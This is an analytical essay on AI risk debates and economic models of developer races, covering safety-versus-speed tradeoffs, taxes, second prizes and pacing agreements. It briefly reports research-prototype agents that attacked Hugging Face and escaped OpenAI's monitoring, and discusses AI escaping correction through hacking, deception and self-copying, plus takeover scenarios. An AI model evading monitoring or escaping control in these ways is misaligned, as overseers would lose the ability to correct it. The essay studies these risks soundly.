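The argument for slow change depends on whether developers need real-world experience to make progress. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the 2025 essay, illustrates the question with two systems. Waymo's driverless cars took about 20 years of development and road trials. In three hours of playing against itself, AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human. If AI research is more like chess, laboratories could build very powerful systems before the rest of society has adapted to the current ones. METR's evidence of faster progress concerns well-specified tasks, the kind most like chess.

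The claim that risks arise only on deployment is hard to reconcile with the attack on Hugging Face, which came from a test of a research prototype. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that giving agents a route to outside computers is a kind of deployment, but then deployment can begin inside a laboratory, long before customers or regulators see the system, and the slow stages of adoption would not protect against it. Control also looks harder than they suggested, since the agents got out despite OpenAI's monitoring.

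In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's claims about slow diffusion and speed limits, and denies that control is enough without alignment. He also argues that evolution did not push human abilities to their limit in skills such as forecasting, so machines may far exceed them. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that human ability isn't fixed by biology, because people also become more capable as their tools improve, including AI. This reply works as long as the tools do what their users want, but it is much less reassuring if the AI is what people are trying to control.

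*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions the comparison between AI and the Industrial Revolution. When machines replaced muscle power, people moved to mental work. If machines replace brain power too, it isn't clear what people would do next. The change could take decades and still lead to a situation that history does little to help us understand.

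Resilience is useful whichever side is right, because better cyberdefence and faster detection of outbreaks help against many dangers. But it takes years to build, and it protects people only from shocks they can survive. A few months of restricted access may be more valuable than Kapoor and Narayanan think if defenders use that time to repair the most exposed systems.

### Can AGI be separated from narrow AI?

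Specialised AI can already help to produce things that nobody could take back once released. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) describe an experiment at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug company in North Carolina, whose researchers used AI to search for toxic molecules. Within hours they had 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and many that the software predicted would be far more toxic. Someone would still have to make and spread a substance to use it as a weapon, but the software needed no general intelligence to produce the list.

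A virus is more worrying because it spreads by itself. The economist Noah Smith, introducing Fist and Khan's essay, writes that AI can already design viruses not found in nature, and he thinks there is a substantial chance that such viruses will kill most people within a decade or two. He thinks it may be a secondary question whether a lone person, a cult or a rogue AI releases one. His estimate is only a personal judgement, but the example shows that a narrow AI could contribute to an existential risk. Naudé and Dimitri's sharp division between narrow AI and AGI is therefore too simple.

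The line is also blurred because generality comes in degrees. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander describes Pinker's view that intelligence isn't a single quantity, and that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that later models will be more intelligent still, and both can be right. Whether mistakes could be corrected depends on how good a system is at the skills that would let it escape correction, such as hacking, deception and copying itself. A model could excel at these and still be too poor at other intellectual work to count as AGI.

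Harm may also build up without any single disaster. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive catastrophes, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, from accumulative ones. In the latter, manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic disruption gradually weaken a society's institutions until the society collapses under a shock it would once have survived. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) similarly treats AI risk as systemic, arising from interactions among capabilities, institutions and infrastructure.

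Gradual harm should be easier to correct because people have longer to notice it, but each step may seem too small to justify a burdensome response, and no one company or product may be clearly to blame. Gradual harm also undermines the idea in Acemoglu and Lensman's model that a year without visible harm is reassuring, because the damage may have been growing throughout it. The difficult part of Kasirzadeh's case is showing that the harm would be permanent. Societies have often recovered from corrupt governments and collapsed economies, so a slow decline counts as existential only if something, perhaps AI-assisted surveillance, prevents recovery.

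AGI still differs from specialised tools in ways that matter for steering. A program that designs viruses does not resist being switched off, but a capable general agent might. A specialised tool also leaves many steps to people, who can fail, lose their nerve or attract police attention, whereas a general agent could do more of those steps itself. A general system could also create several dangers at once. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists takeover by AI, takeover by whoever controls it and new kinds of weapons among the challenges that might arrive together, which would leave governments less time for each.

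These are differences of degree, and none of them begins only when a system becomes AGI. Legal rules need a threshold somewhere, but the reasons for strict steering are irreversible harm, speed and the ability to evade correction. A virus-design tool that anyone can download may therefore need tighter control than a chatbot that can discuss any subject. For the same reasons, the agents of July 2026 already needed special precautions, although they were not AGI.

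## Why rivals skimp on safety: the two models behind the argument

Premise 4 holds that competition can lead AGI developers to neglect safety, even though a catastrophe would harm them too. Naudé and Dimitri took this idea from a model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman developed at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The model, presented in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), shows how much safety a team will give up to win. Naudé and Dimitri then built their own model of which teams enter the race and how much they spend, to work out what governments could do.

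### Trading safety for speed

In the Oxford model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which it can't change, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The losing teams' precautions make no difference, because those teams never finish an AI.

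Suppose one team has a capability of 0.8, another has 0.6, and both choose a safety level of 0.5. The more capable team wins with a score of 0.3 against 0.1. If the weaker team cuts its safety to 0.2, it scores 0.4 and wins instead, but its AI now has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards its rivals. A team with zero enmity doesn't care who builds the AI, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors leave out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

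Each team's capability is random, with every value between 0 and some maximum μ equally likely. The higher μ is, the more skill matters compared with recklessness. If μ is 1, a team with capability 0 could catch up with one with capability μ by dropping all its precautions. If μ is 4, dropping them would close only a quarter of the gap.

### When nobody knows who is ahead

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. Because all the teams are in the same position, they all choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning.

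Now let one team lower its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth es more to it than losing, because the AI succeeds with probability s either way, and a success is worth e more to the team if the AI is its own. The team therefore gains ε × es/μ. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous for nothing. This costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

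s = μ/(en)

If μ/(en) exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). With two teams and both enmity and μ equal to 1, each team takes half the possible precautions and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%.

This result is bad for the teams themselves. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adapts the same model and gives a formula for each team's expected payoff. In the two-team example, each team's payoff is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both were completely safe. With five teams, it is 0.04 instead of 0.2. Every team would be better off if all of them were careful, but even though no team in the model is malicious or mistaken about the danger, one that becomes more careful alone mostly helps a less careful rival win.

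Enmity and the number of teams appear in the formula only as a product, so halving the enmity lowers the risk as much as halving the number of teams. Naudé and Dimitri's summary of the model stresses the number of teams and leaves out enmity. This emphasis shapes the policies they propose, most of which aim to discourage entry or spending.

### Why more information can make the race more dangerous

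A team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses a safety level of x/(e(n − 1) + 1), up to a maximum of 1. More capable teams can be more cautious, and the most capable team still wins.

If every team's capability is public, the most capable team wins and has to worry only about the runner-up, which it leads by Δ. To overtake a leader whose safety level is s, the runner-up has to go below s − Δ, so its AI would succeed with a probability of at most s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. The runner-up gains nothing by overtaking if s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level, or complete safety if its lead is large enough. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.1, the leader takes only a tenth of the possible precautions.

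The table gives the chance of disaster under Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have.

| Enmity | μ | Two teams: no information | Two teams: private | Two teams: public | Five teams: no information | Five teams: private | Five teams: public |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% | 20% | 33% | 45% |
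| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0% | 39% | 10% | 0% | 40% | 22% |

A team that doesn't know where it stands has reason to be careful, because it might win without cutting its precautions. Once it learns that it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, it has much more reason to cut them. A team that learns it has a comfortable lead can be more careful, but only up to the point of complete safety. When skill matters a lot, teams without this information are already at or near that limit, so having it can make them only slightly safer but much less safe.

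Whether private or public information is more dangerous depends on the other parameters. Under private information, the winner is reckless only if it is weak, which requires every other team to be even weaker. This becomes very unlikely as μ rises. Under public information, the winner is reckless whenever the top two teams are close in skill, however skilled they both are. So public information is more dangerous when skill matters a lot, as in the second row. Private information is more dangerous when enmity and μ are low.

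Private information also produces an exception to the rule that more teams mean more danger. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ at 5, the chance of disaster is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because five teams are less likely than two to all be weak. Naudé and Dimitri's claim that avoiding a disaster depends crucially on reducing the number of teams holds in the no-information and public cases, but in the private case it holds only when skill matters less.

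The leading developers of 2026 know a good deal about one another, since anyone can compare their released models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the ratings from Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models answered better. In March the top four companies were within 22 points of one another, on a scale like the one used for chess players. At that gap, people would prefer the top company's model to the fourth company's only about 53% of the time. These ratings are weak evidence of who is closest to AGI, and the companies also have stronger unreleased models. But if the field resembles any of the three cases, it is probably the public one, with a very small lead.

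It doesn't follow that governments should stop developers from publishing test results. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, which models states racing for a dangerous military technology, finds that states compete less when they learn they are far apart and harder when they learn they are close. It also finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. The Oxford model is an extreme case, because even the smallest lead decides the race. The model also leaves out the possibility that a laboratory's rivals could learn about its precautions without learning how capable its next AI system is.

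### How realistic is the race to the bottom?

An enmity of 1 is hard to defend if the disaster is human extinction. The head of a frontier lab might hate losing to a competitor but would normally prefer it to dying. Low enmity is therefore the more natural assumption in a prudential argument, where people's own survival counts.

When enmity is only 0.1, as in the last row of the table, teams that know nothing about their capabilities choose complete safety, even if there are five of them. With private information, however, the chance of disaster is still about 40%. A team wins only if the others are weaker, and weaker teams take fewer precautions, so if it steps aside, a more reckless team wins. Developers who care a great deal about survival can therefore conclude that they should race, and their reasoning is sound as long as they can't make an agreement that binds everyone.

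The model also omits people outside the race. A disaster that kills everybody does far more harm to the rest of the world than to a few companies, but the teams count only their own payoffs. Adding this externality to the model would not change what the teams do, but it would make the gap between their choice and the best choice for everyone much larger.

Other assumptions probably overstate the danger. In the model, every precaution slows a team down, but some safety work makes a product better. Stanford HAI reports that as the best models become harder to tell apart, companies compete more on cost and reliability. A lab that wants business customers therefore has reason to stop its agents from deleting files or inventing figures. It has less reason to pay for precautions against a rare catastrophe that customers would not foresee.

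The model also leaves out any dangers before the race ends, so a losing team in it can be reckless without doing harm. But the attack on Hugging Face came from a test of a research prototype while the race was still going on. If unfinished systems can do serious damage, every developer's carelessness matters, and each additional developer is another possible source of accidents.

People in a laboratory experiment behaved roughly as the theory predicts. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes the experiment, in which pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. A safe choice moved a participant forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps but raised their own risk of a setback. Risk preference alone did not explain the unsafe choices. Participants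 also responded to their opponent's choices, tended to continue as they had begun, and took more risks when they feared falling behind.

The penalty in that experiment fell only on the person who took the risk. Participants cut corners anyway, so competition can encourage risk-taking even when people bear the consequences themselves. But the stakes were small, and a company has a board, lawyers and safety staff who may slow it down, so the experiment is better evidence about the pressure on developers than about how far they give in to it.

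Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a July assessment of nine companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology. Seven outside reviewers graded the companies on 37 indicators, and existential safety was the weakest category across the industry. This fits the model but can't show that competition was the cause. The grades rest largely on what companies publish, and nobody knows how careful the same companies would have been without rivals. Precautions against existential risk are also difficult, so a lone developer might have done badly too.

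### The all-pay contest

Naudé and Dimitri wanted to know how a government could change the number of teams, which the Oxford model simply takes as given. In their all-pay contest, each of two teams decides how much to invest in building AGI. If a team invests x and its rival invests y, its chance of winning is

a·x/(b + x + y)

Here a is the highest chance of success the team could reach, however much it spent. The number b measures how hard it is to approach that maximum. A team with no rival reaches half its maximum by spending b. The two teams' chances usually add up to less than 1, because both may fail to build AGI. The prize is worth 1, and each unit of investment costs c, which does not stand for capability in this model.

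In the basic version, a team wants the highest possible chance of winning and will spend up to the point where it expects to break even. This might describe a government that wants the technology for its own sake, or a company whose founders care more about being first than about profit. The team breaks even when its expected prize equals its cost:

a·x/(b + x + y) = c·x

The x cancels, which leaves x + y = a/c − b. Naudé and Dimitri call a/c − b the competition coefficient. It is the combined investment of both teams at which the team just breaks even. If they spend more than that, the team loses money on average. A higher b or c lowers the coefficient, so it can fall below zero when the technology is very difficult, and then the team doesn't enter.

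A leader with a = 0.5, c = 0.05 and b = 2 has a coefficient of 0.5/0.05 − 2 = 8. A rival that differs only in having a = 0.4 has a coefficient of 6. The leader is willing to invest until the total reaches 8. At that total, the rival would lose money on every unit it invested, so it stays out. The leader therefore invests all 8 units and has a 0.5 × 8/10 = 40% chance of building AGI. Its investment costs 0.4, which equals its expected winnings.

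So only the strongest team invests, even when its advantage is small. Naudé and Dimitri conclude that the race will never have very many teams, and that this eases the control problem. If two teams have exactly the same coefficient, though, the model doesn't determine how they divide the investment, because any split that adds up to the coefficient is an equilibrium.

### What changes when the leader wants a profit

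A leader that maximises profit stops investing much earlier, because each further unit adds less to its chance of winning. That makes room for the rival. If the rival still wants only to win, it invests until the total reaches 6, its own coefficient. The leader invests until another unit would bring in exactly what it costs:

a(b + y)/(b + x + y)² = c

With a total of 6, b + x + y is 8, so 0.5(2 + y)/64 = 0.05. This gives y = 4.4 for the rival and leaves 1.6 for the leader.

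The leader now has a 10% chance of building AGI and the weaker team has a 22% chance, so the chance that anyone builds it falls from 40% to 32%. The weaker team is more than twice as likely as the leader to succeed, despite its worse technology, because it is willing to give up all its profit. This matters for the political problem because a commercially cautious leader may lose to a group that wants power more than money.

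Naudé and Dimitri get this backwards when they preview the model at the end of their literature review. They write that more teams will compete if the strongest one aims for success rather than profit, but in their model only the strongest team invests in that case. If both teams maximise profit, the leader invests 2.4 and the rival 1.5. The result that only one team invests therefore depends on the leader being willing to spend its entire expected prize.

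### Taxing the prize

If a government takes a share t of the prize, the competition coefficient becomes a(1 − t)/c − b. For the original leader, which wants only to win, a 50% tax lowers the coefficient from 8 to 3. It invests 3, and its chance of success falls from 40% to 30%. At 80% the coefficient is zero and the leader gives up. Its chance of building AGI at any lower tax rate is

a − bc/(1 − t)

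This chance falls slowly at first and then quickly as the tax rises. A 20% tax lowers it by only 2.5 percentage points, but raising the tax from 60% to 80% cuts it by 25 points, to zero.

The tax has to fall on the prize, not on profit. If teams could deduct all their spending, even when they lost, an ordinary profit tax would shrink the prize and the costs in the same proportion, so neither the break-even point nor investment would change.

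The tax also has to reach every team. If only the leader pays, a rate above 20% pushes its coefficient below the rival's 6, and the rival takes its place. With a 50% tax on the leader alone, the rival invests 6 and has a 30% chance of building AGI. That is the same chance as when both teams pay, but any AGI would belong to a team the government can't tax.

Naudé and Dimitri recommend the tax partly as a way to reduce competition. Their basic model has only one team, so the tax can't reduce the number of competitors, and that team stays in until it gives up altogether. When the leader maximises profit and the rival wants to win, the rival drops out only once the tax reaches about 69%. Below that rate, both teams spend less but stay in.

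### Adding a second prize

The contest so far is winner-takes-all. Donald Trump described the real race the same way when he signed an accord with AI companies in September 2026, saying "you're probably not going to have a second place" (IANS, *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*). But a company that fails to build AGI may still end up with something it can sell. Naudé and Dimitri add this intermediate outcome, or second prize, and find that it raises the chance of AGI.

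Suppose investment can also lead to a lesser product worth 0.2, and the leader's chance of that is 0.5x/(b + x + y). Each unit of investment now brings in more, so the coefficient rises to (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2)/0.05 − 2 = 10. The leader has less to lose from failure, so it invests 10 instead of 8, which raises its chance of AGI from 40% to about 42%.

However, the result depends on who gets the second prize. If the 0.2 goes to the runner-up whenever the other team builds AGI, the weaker team benefits from entering because it can collect something even if it loses. The table shows this outcome alongside those of the taxes. Both teams want to win and will spend until they break even.

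| Policy or prize | Leader invests | Rival invests | Chance that someone builds AGI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One prize, no tax | 8 | 0 | 40% |
| 50% tax on both teams | 3 | 0 | 30% |
| 50% tax on the leader only | 0 | 6 | 30% |
| 80% tax on both teams | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Lesser product worth 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 42% |
| 0.2 for the runner-up | 5.5 | 3.6 | 38% |

With a prize for the runner-up, total investment rises from 8 to about 9, but the chance of AGI falls because the weaker team spends less effectively. In these examples, a second prize always increases investment but can raise or lower the chance of AGI.

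Naudé and Dimitri conclude that an intermediate prize makes AGI more likely, and public control therefore more urgent. Yet they also recommend a second prize as a policy. On their own model, this looks like a mistake because the policy would increase the danger it is meant to reduce.

### The missing safety variable

The contest model has no safety variable s, so teams can't choose how careful to be, and the model treats an AGI that works the same as one that kills everybody. The tax lowers the chance of any AGI, so it reduces the chances of a disastrous AGI and a good one in the same proportion. The contest model doesn't imply that fewer or poorer teams would build a safer system. Naudé and Dimitri borrow that link from the Oxford model.

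Borrowing it is harder than it looks, because the two models describe different races. In the Oxford model, the number of teams is fixed, investment plays no part, and some team always builds the AI. If the contest's basic result were true and only one team invested, the Oxford model would predict complete safety whenever μ is at least as large as the enmity, which would leave little for a tax to improve.

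A better way to join the two models is to add the tax and the second prize to the Oxford model and see how they affect safety. A team's level of care depends on how much worse losing is than winning, as a share of the value of winning. With no policy, that share is the enmity e. If a tax takes a share t of the winner's payoff, it becomes (e − t)/(1 − t). If each loser receives a second prize v whenever the winner's AI succeeds, it becomes e − v.

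With five teams, no information, μ at 1 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 60%. A 20% tax lowers it to 47%, and a second prize worth 0.2 lowers it to 33%. If enmity is 1, the chance of disaster is 80% with or without the tax, because the tax reduces what a team stands to lose from a disaster just as much as what it stands to gain from winning. The second prize lowers the chance to 75%.

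This gives Naudé and Dimitri's recommendation a better defence than their own model does. A second prize may bring more money into the race, but it also makes losing more bearable, so teams take more precautions. In the example with an enmity of 0.5, the gain in safety is far larger than the two-point rise in the chance of AGI. The defence works only if money can make up for losing. A second prize would have much less effect on rivals who fear that the winner will dominate them.

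The second-prize scheme also requires that the prize be paid only if nobody causes a disaster. A developer that receives it in advance, or however the race ends, has less reason to care who wins but no more reason to be careful. How a government could run such a scheme, or the procurement programme that Naudé and Dimitri also propose, is a separate and harder problem.

### Half a dozen rivals

Naudé and Dimitri expected about half a dozen serious contenders for AGI. Counts from 2026 range from five to nine, depending on the definition of "serious".

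Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power of five leading American developers at the end of 2025, measured as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's lab 1.0 million and SpaceXAI, also called xAI, 0.6 million. All five companies signed the September accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) counts six corporate signatories. The sixth is Nvidia, which mainly supplies the others with chips.

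Counts that include other countries are higher. Stanford HAI put six companies in the top tier in March, two of them Chinese. In September Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, listed seven leading labs in the order Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI, Moonshot, Z.ai and Google. Moonshot and Z.ai are Chinese. The nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) include Alibaba, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, all of which are further from the front.

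The forecast was good, but it doesn't follow from the model. If the leader wanted only to win, the other four American companies should have stopped investing, but they have done the opposite. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, and Anthropic has also been securing more computing power. This looks much more like the versions of the model in which companies care about profit or can win a second prize.

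Second prizes do exist for AI companies that trail the leaders. Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reports that in May 2026 customers of OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, used the top Chinese labs' models about as much as those of the top American labs, although the Chinese models were some months behind. The Chinese models cost far less to run, and many customers find them good enough. SpaceXAI's parent company has a different second prize, the income from renting some of its computing power to Anthropic and Google.

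In the contest model, a rival's spending also can only hurt a team's chances, but in practice it can help. American companies complain that Chinese labs train their models on the outputs of American ones, a method called distillation. A follower that can copy cheaply has a good reason to stay in the race, and the leader's investment makes the follower stronger. Taxes and second prizes would then work differently than they do in the model, since money that one team spends partly benefits everyone.

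Supporters of an AGI race sometimes argue that market success is not the prize that matters. If the first AGI gives its owner a decisive advantage, present sales to companies that want cheap software matter little, and Trump may be right about second place. Nobody has evidence yet on whether it would give that advantage. The same companies are using the same computers to compete in the commercial race of 2026, which has many prizes, and in the race for AGI, which may have only one.

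A field with few labs isn't necessarily safe, because under public information, safety depends on the leader's margin over the runner-up. In July, Artificial Analysis found GPT-5.6 Sol within one point of Claude Fable 5 on its index, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 within three. Rivals this close would leave the leader very little room for caution. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also finds that each lab races harder when there are more labs.

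Removing one team might not help much, though. With no information, an enmity of 1 and μ at 1, going from six teams to five lowers the chance of disaster only from 83% to 80%, while going from three to two lowers it from 67% to 50%. With six teams, halving enmity lowers it from 83% to 67%, as much as removing three teams. With as many competitors as there are today, a government that wants more caution would do better to make losing less bad for the teams than to push out one competitor.

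## When competing developers would slow down

In the Oxford model, each team chooses its level of safety once and can't react to what the others do. Real developers watch one another for years and can change course. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement to slow down together is very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask what makes coordination so hard.

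Their model is one of several recent models of when rivals would hold back. In some of these, danger builds up during the race, and developers can respond to what their rivals do. The predicted outcomes range from near-certain disaster to voluntary restraint, mostly because the models make different assumptions about what a developer can see and whether its restraint changes anyone else's behaviour.

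### Pacing against a rising safety threshold

In September, the same two economists published a second model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). Two firms each choose a speed of development, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays within what safety research can handle. Once it goes beyond that, both firms face a hazard (a yearly rate of disaster), and a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits.

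A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability advances at full speed, and shrink at rate β as its rival's does. If both firms race, profits grow at α − β a year. If both keep to the speed of safety research, profits grow at only g(α − β). Pacing therefore costs each firm (1 − g)(α − β) a year in growth, and in return it escapes the hazard. Firms that are level with each other and with the safety threshold jointly gain by pacing when

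effective hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The effective hazard is the constant yearly hazard that would give racing the same value to the firms as the real hazard does. If the real hazard is constant, the two are equal.

Suppose g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.1 a year. Profits grow by 10% a year in a race and 5% a year under pacing, so the cutoff hazard is 5% a year. If the firms discount future profits at 12% a year, pacing is worth 1/(0.12 − 0.05), or 14.3 times this year's profit. Racing is worth 20 times this year's profit if the hazard is 3%, but only 10 times if it is 8%.

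Firms may still race even when both would gain from slowing down. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps going gives up the return on its own capability and gains nothing, because the rival's progress still reduces its profits. Racing remains an equilibrium until the hazard passes a higher cutoff, (1 − g)α. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.1, this cutoff is 10% a year. The firms race when the hazard is below 5%. Above 10%, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing isn't. Between the two cutoffs, both firms would prefer to pace, but each does better by racing if it expects the other to race. A credible promise could end the race here without changing what the firms earn from winning.

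These cutoffs look high compared with the forecasts. The AI experts' 3% chance of extinction by 2100 averages about 0.04% a year. But the risk may be concentrated in the few years when capability is ahead of safety, and a 5% risk in one such year would just reach the lower cutoff. The assumption about profit growth matters as much as the timing of the risk. If racing made profits grow at 100% a year, the lower cutoff would be 50% a year, and firms that cared only about profit would almost never slow down.

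The firms in the model count only their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing becomes easier to sustain if firms also care about the harm a disaster would do to everyone else. The cutoff is the hazard at which a slowdown becomes profitable for shareholders, but people whose lives are at stake would want one at a much lower hazard. Faster safety research also makes firms more willing to slow down. With a constant hazard, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the cutoff from 5% to 2% a year, because firms give up less growth by waiting for safety to keep up.

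Firms that wait too long to agree on a slowdown may also stop wanting one. If AI is already ahead of safety research, it stays dangerous during a pause, so the firms lose growth and still face the hazard until safety research catches up. With the example's figures and a hazard of 8%, two evenly matched firms would pause if catching up took less than about three years. If it took longer, both would do better to keep racing.

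The model assumes that everyone knows where the safety threshold is. Actual labs disagree about how safe their systems are, and an overconfident lab could race while believing it is pacing.

### What a firm has to see before it slows down

Between the two cutoffs, firms can sustain pacing by threatening to race. Each firm keeps to the agreed speed as long as its rival does, but races from then on if it catches the rival going faster. The threat weakens if firms can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm's research becomes visible only when it deploys the resulting model, after some lag. A firm that cheats can build a lead during the lag, and its rival then responds too late to take that lead away.

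With the figures above, pacing is possible with a lag of up to about three years if the hazard is 6% a year, and about eleven years if it is 8%. These limits are long only because growth, hazard and discounting are all slow in the example. If all three were ten times as fast, the three-year limit would fall to less than four months. A lag of that length is realistic, because frontier labs use their newest models internally before releasing them. If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, even perfect visibility doesn't produce pacing, and if it is above the upper cutoff, pacing is possible at any lag.

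*Racing to Ruin* assumes that stopping is permanent. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where two equally advanced firms would gain less from a further advance, in proportion to their profits, than they would lose to the hazard. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and stop too. Competition still pushes the technology further than one firm would take it if its rival had never started. In one example, a firm without a rival would stop at about 1.9 on the model's technology scale, while two rivals might go as far as 3.5, where the hazard is almost twice as high.

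The result can be much worse if firms are slow to notice that a rival has stopped. The firm that stops first falls behind, and it remains exposed to the danger its rival is creating until the rival notices. When detection is slow enough, there is one equilibrium in which both firms race until a disaster happens, and it is certain to happen eventually.

### How much of the race comes from the prize

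Gan gives a numerical model of a race between three labs. The race takes place during a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human experts in every field. Each lab devotes a constant share of its computing power to capability research, which it chooses, and another 5% to safety, and uses the rest to serve customers. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower lab has more of it when it reaches each level of capability.

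| Situation | Computing power used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, no prize for being early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule binds all three labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
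| Four or five labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule nearly halts capability research. The labs still reach the end within six years because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so it grows nearly 3,000-fold in 69 months.

Gan explains why the labs go so much faster on their own by asking how much a month's delay must lower the cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly hazards, before a lab will accept it. The labs discount the future at 0.25% a month, so under a rule common to all three, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points is enough. A lab that slows down alone protects all three labs but counts only the benefit to itself, so it needs a reduction three times as large, 0.75 points. It also gives up some of its chance of winning the commercial prize, which raises the required reduction by another 7.5 points. A racing lab therefore rejects any month of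 delay that lowers the hazard by less than about 8.3 points, 33 times what the labs would require if they acted together.

The two forces reinforce each other, so there is no single correct way to divide the extra risk between them. If the prize first stops depending on speed, the risk drops from 75% to 12%, which closes about 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each lab first counts all the hazard that its own research creates, the risk falls to 33%, and the prize accounts for only the remaining 39% of the gap. The prize's average share across the two orders is 65%. That share is partly a result of Gan setting the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research.

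One lab's restraint does much less than a common rule. If a single lab cuts its research to 0.06% of its computing power, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%, about a quarter of what the common rule achieves. Small acts of restraint may do even less. When three labs are nearly even, rivals respond by slowing down only if the prize is worth more than three times the business value each lab would have anyway. With six labs, it must be worth more than 24 times that value, and otherwise the rivals speed up. The accord that six companies signed in September leaves these incentives in place because it sets no limit on speed.

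Gan describes the inputs as a scenario, not estimates. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, and the prize's average share of the gap falls to 44%. At 5%, the median answer in the survey of AI researchers, a month's delay from the racing pace removes 0.31 points of hazard, barely more than the 0.25 that a common rule requires. A drastic slowdown therefore makes sense in this model only if the danger is well above what most researchers expect. It also requires safety research to make progress in the extra time. Without that progress, Gan finds, labs would not slow down at all, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

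The common rule maximises the labs' own payoffs and ignores everyone who would die during the delay. But by the test used earlier for a one-year delay, a delay of just over four years is worthwhile for people now alive if it removes about three percentage points of risk, and in both of Gan's scenarios it removes far more.

### Why a worse disaster may not deter anyone

Competing developers might not stop even if the possible disaster were severe. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and the more firms there are, the more of the industry's resources go to speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed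 over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

They are more hopeful than Gan about restraint by a single company. If one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. They also find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner but can make it safer when there are few firms, because those firms have room to spend on safety as well.

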